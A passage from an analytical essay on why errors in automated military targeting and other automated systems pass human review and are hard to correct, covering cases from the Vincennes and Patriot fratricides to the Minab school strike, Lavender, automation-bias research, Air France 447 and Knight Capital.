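Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer who later reconstructed the events, traced the confusion to a change of track number. *Vincennes* had given the airliner track number 4474, while another American ship, the *Sides*, was tracking it as 4131. By her account, Aegis recognised that both numbers referred to one aircraft and kept 4131. The number 4474 then passed to an American naval aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the *Vincennes* crew asked about 4474, the answer described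 the naval aircraft, which was descending. Ding treats this account as possible but unproven. Another explanation is that an operator mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude.

The display also made checking difficult. It showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad, during a battle. Matt Jaffe had worked on Aegis in the 1970s as an engineer at its maker, RCA, and had served on ships with earlier systems. He had pressed for a display of the trend, and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it.

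If Dotterway is right, the reassigned number is close to the kind of failure Perrow described. A sensible routine change on one network happened to coincide with a landing far away, and the crew had four minutes to discover this. Perrow's theory does little to explain the missing trend display, since an engineer had identified that weakness years before. Ding explains this omission much better, and argues that designers should also have added an alert for changed track numbers. Leveson's model covers both problems, because in each the crew lacked the feedback to correct a false picture of the situation. The model does not show which problem mattered more.

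High-reliability theory focuses on the people involved. A fellow officer told *Newsweek* that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. The Navy also blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack read the evidence as one, though later researchers put more weight on information overload and clumsy displays. Some evidence suggests that a different crew could have done better. David Carlson, who commanded the less sophisticated *Sides*, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat, although his ship was not the one that seemed to be under attack.

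The official report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Ding puts a lot of weight on this count, which shows where the investigators were looking but not what caused the accident. His evidence from the General Accounting Office is stronger, because the auditors did their interviews before the shootdown. They found that crews in Aegis trials could often work out when a test threat would appear and from which direction. The Navy would have learned little from such trials about how a surprised crew would read the display.

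A trend arrow might have saved the airliner. But the crew also believed it was an F-14, and some of them might have recommended firing even if they had known it was climbing.

### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Fifteen years later, in the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents within about ten days. On the night of 22–23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it, though nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot.

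Ding divides the three incidents by the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war to get a rate of 25 percent. The Patriot fired at a friendly aircraft in only two of the three incidents, and 12 engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. Even so, this was a very bad record for a system whose functions include telling friends from enemies.

The causes differed. The Tornado crew died because the battery classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query with a code that marks an aircraft as friendly, was probably not working. In the F/A-18C case, several Patriot radars were operating close together and following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced false tracks that looked like incoming ballistic missiles.

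| Fact | Theory it supports | Theory it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring radars created false missile tracks | Perrow: the parts interacted in a way that was hard to foresee | High reliability: more practice might not have exposed it |
| Exercises had already revealed poor friend-or-foe identification | Ding: a known fault survived into service | Perrow: nothing about it was unforeseen |
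| Testers knew the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but crews' training left this out | Ding and high reliability | Perrow |
| Crews were inexperienced and relied heavily on the automatic classification | High reliability | Ding, unless poor design explains the reliance |
| The battery that hit the Tornado lacked equipment to receive the wider air picture | Leveson: missing feedback | Perrow |

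A Pentagon review in 2005 said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification problem. Ding attributes this to Raytheon, the contractor, which had developed the Patriot's software by the waterfall method since the 1980s and left crews to cope with its flaws. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. Hawley set out to study whether Patriot crews were vigilant enough and ended up warning against blaming them too much.

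Ding and the British investigators disagree about whether a better crew could have saved the Tornado. The British Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information. But in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Dhruv Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reports that the area had no anti-radiation missile threat. He argues that a deliberate pause could have let the system correct its classification or given the crew time to check the track by other means.

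Both can be right, because the mistake created the one-minute deadline. The crew had plenty of time to check a Tornado flying home, but once the software had labelled it a missile, they believed it was about to hit the battery and that they had no time to question the label. The *Vincennes* crew were in a similar position once they took the airliner for an attacking fighter. In cases like these, complexity makes diagnosis take longer, and a wrong identification can also shorten the time people think they have for it.

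### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Navy had another such accident in the Red Sea on 21 December 2024. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and the ships with it. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the group with drones and cruise missiles for several hours. *Gettysburg* mistook two F/A-18F jets coming in to land on the carrier for anti-ship missiles. By Shukla's timeline, the ship detected them at 23:23 UTC, fired at the leading jet at 23:24 and at the other about 40 seconds later. The crew of the leading jet ejected before the missile struck. The second missile missed by one or two aircraft lengths.

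Several of the group's systems were already down or degraded. The ship's IFF system had been failing about eleven times a day in the previous week, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the operators on duty did not know it was down. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been out for about three hours that evening. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was having problems, according to The War Zone.

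That accumulation looks like a normal accident, but the IFF and data-link faults were hardly hidden. The crew had logged the IFF failures but had not properly reported them to their superiors. The information needed for a safer decision was on the ship but had not reached the decision-makers.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser *Gettysburg* and poor cohesion across the group. This diagnosis is consistent with high-reliability theory, and the ship's schedule supports it, since *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's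 technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

The summary leaves out the faulty equipment, but officers who briefed reporters said that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the accident. This supports Ding's argument that crews inherit faults from software development, though it does not establish that the waterfall method produced these faults. A fleet-wide fault also cannot be the whole explanation, because more than 30 American warships had fought in the region and *Gettysburg* is the only one known to have shot down a friendly jet.

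The accident also exposed the weakness of command by negation. The captain could fire within about a minute of detection unless his superiors on the carrier forbade it, and they first had to realise what was happening. One of the aircrews called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. At one missile every 40 seconds, the ship could have fired seven or eight in that time. It had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The small number of targets and the need for a human decision before each shot probably limited the potential damage more than the chain of command did.

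### Fast mistakes without automation

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". To anyone who remembered the Tornado, this sounded as if a missile battery had again misclassified a friendly aircraft.

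Within two days, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the case no longer considered ground fire the leading theory and suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that a single F/A-18 might have shot down all three F-15Es. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. He thought it "pretty hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft".

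Neither government appears to have published its findings by 6 December 2026, so the account of the pilot's role still rests on unnamed sources. It is not known whether the American jets' IFF was on, and an equipment fault may have contributed. If the reports are correct, one pilot made the same mistake three times in quick succession, which is the kind of repeated error people often fear from machines.

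An older case is stronger evidence because its investigations are complete. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots intercepted two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, flew past to identify them by eye, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, killing 26 people. No software had classified the helicopters as enemies. The pilots had not expected to find Army helicopters there, and the controllers aboard a radar aircraft, who knew about the helicopters' flight, did not warn them.

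The same problem recurred on 4 December 2026, when an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The pilot ejected safely, and the military has not yet explained why the other aircraft fired. Two days later the Pentagon said it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term covers both a pilot who misreads a silhouette and a battery that misclassifies a radar track, although the first error calls for better recognition training and the second for better software.

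## Detection: why errors pass human review

When an armed force picks a fixed target from a file, the people who review that file are usually the last who can catch a mistake before the missile lands. In the Red Sea, an American aircrew could radio the *Gettysburg* and ask it to stop shooting, but a building has no radio or IFF equipment.

### How a wrong entry comes to look right

A reviewer typically sees coordinates, a label such as "naval facility", a photograph and perhaps a confidence score. A wrong entry has all of these too, and it may have been correct when an analyst wrote it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. If the photograph is as old as the label, the two will match, and comparing them will reassure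 the reviewer even if the building has since changed.

Provenance, the record of where a fact came from and when, often gets lost as the fact moves between systems. For example, an analyst might write that a building is "probably a barracks" and cite an image from 2012. A clerk enters "barracks" in a database, and a planner later sees a red square on a map that shows neither the analyst's doubt nor the image's date. Sometimes nobody can establish afterwards whether AI was used at all. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had played a role.

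Confidence scores can mislead because they usually measure something narrower than the reviewer needs to know. A 95 percent score from an image-recognition program estimates how closely a building resembles a certain type, not who uses it now. Pentagon figures from 2024, which Air Force Times repeated in March 2026, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, but even a program that identifies every object in a picture correctly is no help if the picture is out of date.

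Language models add fluent explanations, which can have a similar effect. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all consult the same record. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 wrong ones, and three reviewers check it in turn, each catching 80 percent of the errors that reach them. If their checks are independent, an average of 0.16 errors per list get through, or about one for every six lists. But if ten of the 20 errors come from a database that all three reviewers trust, those ten get through every time, and a fourth reviewer using the same database would miss them too.

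On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but worked out its position wrongly. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that July that two reviews before the strike had checked the target against databases and found nothing wrong. The databases still did not show where the embassy had moved in 1996.

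### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, which psychologists call an error of omission. It can also lead them to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, an error of commission.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simple flight simulator to test whether people overlook events that an automated aid misses and follow the aid when it is wrong. Students watched a set of gauges that were always accurate, and some also had an aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it missed, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time,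 even though the gauges showed the correct reading.

Professional pilots made the same kinds of error. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, an automated message warned of an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Reviewers questioned in an inquiry into a mistaken strike may likewise sincerely believe that they checked.

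Expertise offers some protection against wrong automated suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

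In an experiment designed to resemble military decisions, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) briefly showed more than 500 volunteers images marked as enemies or civilians and asked them to decide which to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance.

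Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) ran a larger study with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course. But the participants were members of the public whose choices had no consequences, and an officer who has watched a system fail may be more careful.

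In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, physicians who had taken a course on using AI still made worse diagnoses when some of the AI's advice was wrong. The researchers gave 44 physicians six medical cases with advice from a language model. Half received correct advice throughout, while the others received advice with errors inserted into three cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second. Because the trial compared only these two groups, it does not show how the physicians would have done without advice.

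People can also trust machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often abandoned it, even when it made better forecasts than they did. An army could therefore have new users who accept everything and experienced ones who ignore good warnings.

Better software may make the remaining errors harder to spot because they are rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for an object. They missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained it, but 30 percent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 99 valid targets in a row has little reason to expect that the next one is a school, and may be more likely to miss the error.

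Few published experiments involve serving officers reviewing real targets under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that tests of the software alone reveal little about how a system will behave in a hierarchy where people are short of time, or about how far its users will rely on it. Laboratory evidence shows that automation bias is common, but it cannot establish the error rate in a targeting headquarters.

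### The arithmetic of review

The first day's pace in Iran, one target every 86 seconds, is also the time that a single review team would have had for each target if it worked without a break. Parallel teams would have had proportionally longer:

**time per target = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets**

US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The table below also uses the White House's 38-day total. Its last column assumes 20 teams, only for illustration.

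| Period | Targets per day | One team | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| First 12 days | About 460 | 3 minutes | 63 minutes |
| First 38 days | About 340 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |

People could verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day, although a commentary in Responsible Statecraft claims they cannot. At half an hour per target, the work would take 500 hours, which 21 teams could do in a day if they worked round the clock in shifts. American intelligence agencies employ thousands of analysts and could have provided that many teams, but the strike totals do not show whether they did.

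Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the United States has built up its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. People review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so a building on the list may have received days of attention before a missile hits it.

However, an earlier review can catch only errors that existed at the time. An analyst who spent a week on a building in 2012 could not have seen a fence that appeared in 2016. The chance of catching a newer error depends on how much time people have spent on the target since it last changed. For a building that has been on the list for years, that may be little more than the final check. A single team doing that check on 1,000 targets over 48 hours has less than three minutes for each.

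The arithmetic matters more for targets found after a war has started, because nobody has had years to study them. Maven can process damage reports from one strike and produce a new target list in minutes, according to the Arms Control Association, and reviewers who keep up with those lists have no earlier files to rely on.

### Maven and the school at Minab

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone footage with image recognition. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and Palantir later took over (Defense One, 2026). Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one picture of the battlefield. It can suggest and rank targets, and propose which unit should strike each one and with what weapon. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it did the work of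 eight or nine separate systems.

Reports disagree about what Claude does in Maven. The Decoder reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a *New York Times* article, carried by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude does not directly create targets, and Albergotti describes its job as scanning and summarising documents.

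On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. American officials told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, though the government has not formally accepted blame.

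Satellite images from 2013 show the school inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database still listed the building as part of a naval facility.

In 2019 an analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders who needed it. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

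The *New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence became visible, so its age alone cannot explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the image, or somebody saw the fence and did not realise what it meant.

The Americans had several ways to catch the error. Officers who receive old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, are supposed to check it against newer imagery. Analysts can also verify the intelligence behind a target, a procedure called target vetting. Vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

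In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Automation bias does not explain that decision, because the officials overrode a correct warning. If much of the database was equally old, the warnings may have appeared so often that staff treated them as routine. That would also be a failure of review, but telling staff to be more sceptical of software would not fix it.

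### Bad data or too much trust in AI?

The people Albergotti interviewed blame human analysts. They say planners had chosen the compound as a target long before the war, and analysts missed changes on the ground and public information about the school. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

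Later reports put more of the blame on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg investigation, published in September, that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The investigation found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, adds that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, also describes several failures in sequence. Erfan's headline names AI as the only cause, which goes further than the reported findings support.

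The two accounts mostly concern different parts of the same failure. Bad data explains why the school was on the list, and haste or misplaced trust may explain why nobody took it off. The Belgrade bombing shows that bad data can be enough to cause such a strike, so the same school could have been destroyed in a slower war with Iran. Tenet said the embassy strike was the only one in the campaign that his agency had organised, so neither AI nor a long list of targets was to blame.

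CNN's report that people skipped a check for expediency is the best evidence that speed mattered at Minab. Staffing mattered too. Central Command had one person working on preventing civilian casualties when the war began, according to NPR's reporting in Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. The case against Maven is weaker because it rests on accounts of a review that the Pentagon has not released. Overreliance would have been a serious mistake if staff assumed that Maven would detect a change in a building's use, since it could only display what the database contained. If they knew its limits but had no time to check other sources, the problem was the schedule.

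Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, because software can compare satellite images in detail and search public listings. This is plausible, but it depends on when people use the software. By his account, a reviewer who notices an anomaly can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. A comparison requested this way cannot catch errors that no reviewer notices. It would be more useful to run the comparison on every old entry, or to check each one automatically against a service such as Google Maps, as some targeting specialists have suggested to the *Los Angeles Times*.

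Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a dying career after two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work. He told Albergotti that armed forces risk "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs" and cutting critical human review short. A shortage of trained reviewers increases that risk, because an overstretched team has more reason to accept what the software proposes.

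The official inquiry could settle some of this. An outside general submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting in July. The review that Bloomberg described in September was still unpublished.

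The public therefore does not know who dismissed the warnings, how long anyone spent on the entry or whether Maven ranked the school as a target. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, investigators in March did not fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. It is also unclear how many other entries on the first day's list were equally old. Officials reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but working out what had gone wrong took days, and other strikes went ahead in the meantime.

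### Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises a different problem because the disputed entries were people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 report in *+972 Magazine*, that a system called Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said that at its height it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second system, Where's Daddy, alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* groups both with Habsora, which recommended buildings to bomb.

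The officers described very little review. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were mistakes. Checking the target's sex would catch a mistake only if the person wrongly listed was a woman. It would miss a man with the same name as a militant, or one who had been given a militant's old phone. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence, where those mistakes might have shown.

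Israel's army rejected this account in a statement to the *Guardian*. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people approved for attack. The army also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own rules.

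The two accounts disagree mainly about what the analysts did. They differ less about the software than they first appear to, because a database that combines evidence about people can also be used to rank them, whatever its owners call it. The army described its rules, while the officers described what they remembered of the first weeks of the war, and an army can have strict rules that busy staff do not follow. Records of how long each approval took, and how often analysts rejected a name, would be much better evidence than either account.

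Some later accounts go beyond the original reporting. Responsible Statecraft calls Lavender the best "forensically documented" example of empty human approval and says the checks took "a few seconds". The evidence comes from six anonymous officers, and outsiders have not examined the system or its logs. The officers' accounts still deserve to be taken seriously because they were in a position to know, and particularly because several described practices that reflected badly on themselves.

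Some of the harm came from a decision about acceptable losses rather than from haste. The officers said that their superiors allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Civilians would have died under that rule even if every name on the list had been right.

### Does approval amount to control?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses in Congress raised concerns about this gap between approving a strike and controlling it. They spoke before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that holds hearings but does not write laws. The hearing notice, the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which had called in June for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Nobody from Central Command or Palantir was on the list,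 so the hearing could not establish how reviewers had worked in Iran.

David Deptula, a supporter of military AI who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can. On this view, Maven is safe in principle as long as a commander makes the final decision.

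The experiments on automation bias make that distinction hard to rely on. Holbrook's volunteers were free to ignore the robot, but most still changed their answers. As with Scharre's semi-autonomous drone, a person's approval gives real control only if that person would probably have refused a wrong target.

Rejection rates cannot show whether reviewers have that kind of control, because a team that approves 99 percent of its list may be careless or may have an excellent list. Airports address a similar problem by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and counting how many screeners find. A targeting headquarters could test its reviewers with false entries, including some with old photographs and matching labels. It would have to do so in exercises, because a false entry that reviewers missed in wartime could send a missile to a real address.

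## Correction: why a known failure is hard to stop

Once people know a system is failing, they may need to stop it, reverse its effects and fix the cause of the failure. These jobs can take very different lengths of time. If a washing machine floods a kitchen, its owner can turn off the water in seconds, but the floor takes a day to dry and the plumber may not come for a week.

Nobody could reverse the strike on the school at Minab. Correcting the school's entry in the target database would have taken minutes, but finding every other outdated entry could have taken months. To prevent similar mistakes in the meantime, Central Command would have had to pause strikes on every target with an old entry.

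Correction time, the last term in the formula for harm, ends when the process stops. With weapons, usually little of the harm can be undone after that.

### Taking over from a machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person who supervises a machine is badly placed to take over from it. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest, often emergencies, to the operator. The operator then mostly watches, and has to act only when something has gone wrong.

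By then the operator may not know what the process has been doing. In plants that people ran by hand, Bainbridge notes, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This helped them predict where it was heading, which the dials did not show. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for this. The automation may also have masked the fault, because a controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate.

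Operators' skills also fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. An operator who has lost this skill can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own last correction. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

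Bainbridge drew on earlier research and ran no experiment of her own, and her half-hour figure comes from industrial plants, where conditions often change slowly. A later test supports part of her argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation in stages. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even though many seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If that holds for other operators, their ability to diagnose a failure declines more than their manual skill.

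Researchers have most thoroughly measured how long people take to regain control from automation in cars that drive themselves until they need help. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and the slowest needed 25.7 seconds. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers who had taken back control needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

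| Measure | Time | Distance a car covers at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover (Zhang) | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
| Slowest driver (Eriksson and Stanton) | 25.7 seconds | 800 metres |
| Steering settles (Merat) | 35–40 seconds | 1.1–1.25 kilometres |

People respond worse when they are hurried. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner than drivers given seven, but braked more and checked their mirrors less.

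These figures cannot be applied directly to a missile battery. The driving times are too short as a guide because the drivers usually heard an alarm, already knew how to drive and only had to brake or steer, while a missile crew has to work out whether a target is real. But a crew on duty is trained for the task and shares it among several people, whereas many of the drivers were reading or playing games. The gap between having control and using it well probably does apply to missile crews, and one air accident shows how large it can be.

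### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became unreliable, so the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting, leaving the two pilots in the cockpit to fly the plane. The loss of data also disabled the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

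The pilots only had to keep the nose and the engine power roughly where they were until the readings came back, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed down and stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling back for most of the descent. The captain returned after about a minute and a half and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

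The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never identified the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, then stopped because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers treated the data as invalid. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but when the pilot briefly did so, the data became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose silenced it. His colleague could not feel what he was doing, because the two control sticks on an Airbus move independently.

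This is close to what Bainbridge described, except that these pilots had never learned the skill, rather than losing it over time. The BEA found that neither of the two had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The machine's speed had little to do with the accident. The pilots had four minutes, far longer than the Patriot crew had with the Tornado, and they had full authority and working controls. A stop button would have been useless, because the autopilot had already stopped. Air France knew that this type of tube could ice up and had only just begun replacing it, so bad equipment is another possible explanation, but other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and landed safely.

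### Knight Capital

Knight Capital could stop a failure much more easily than a flight crew can, because a broker can disconnect from the market, whereas a crew has to keep the aircraft flying. Knight still took about 45 minutes to stop its own software on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that closed the case brought by the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings, and the SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million.

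The trouble began with an old function called Power Peg in Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders even after the customer's order was full.

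In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The software reused a setting that had once switched on older code called Power Peg. Reusing the setting was safe as long as the old code was gone. A technician updated seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's computers began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so the warning went unused.

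Once trading began, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But that account held trades from several sources, so they could not tell where these came from, and the monitoring tool ran late when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the failure much worse, because the old code was still on those servers and incoming orders now set off Power Peg there too. Removing the new software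 was a sensible guess, since it had gone live that morning and undoing the latest change is often the right move.

At a constant rate, Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute:

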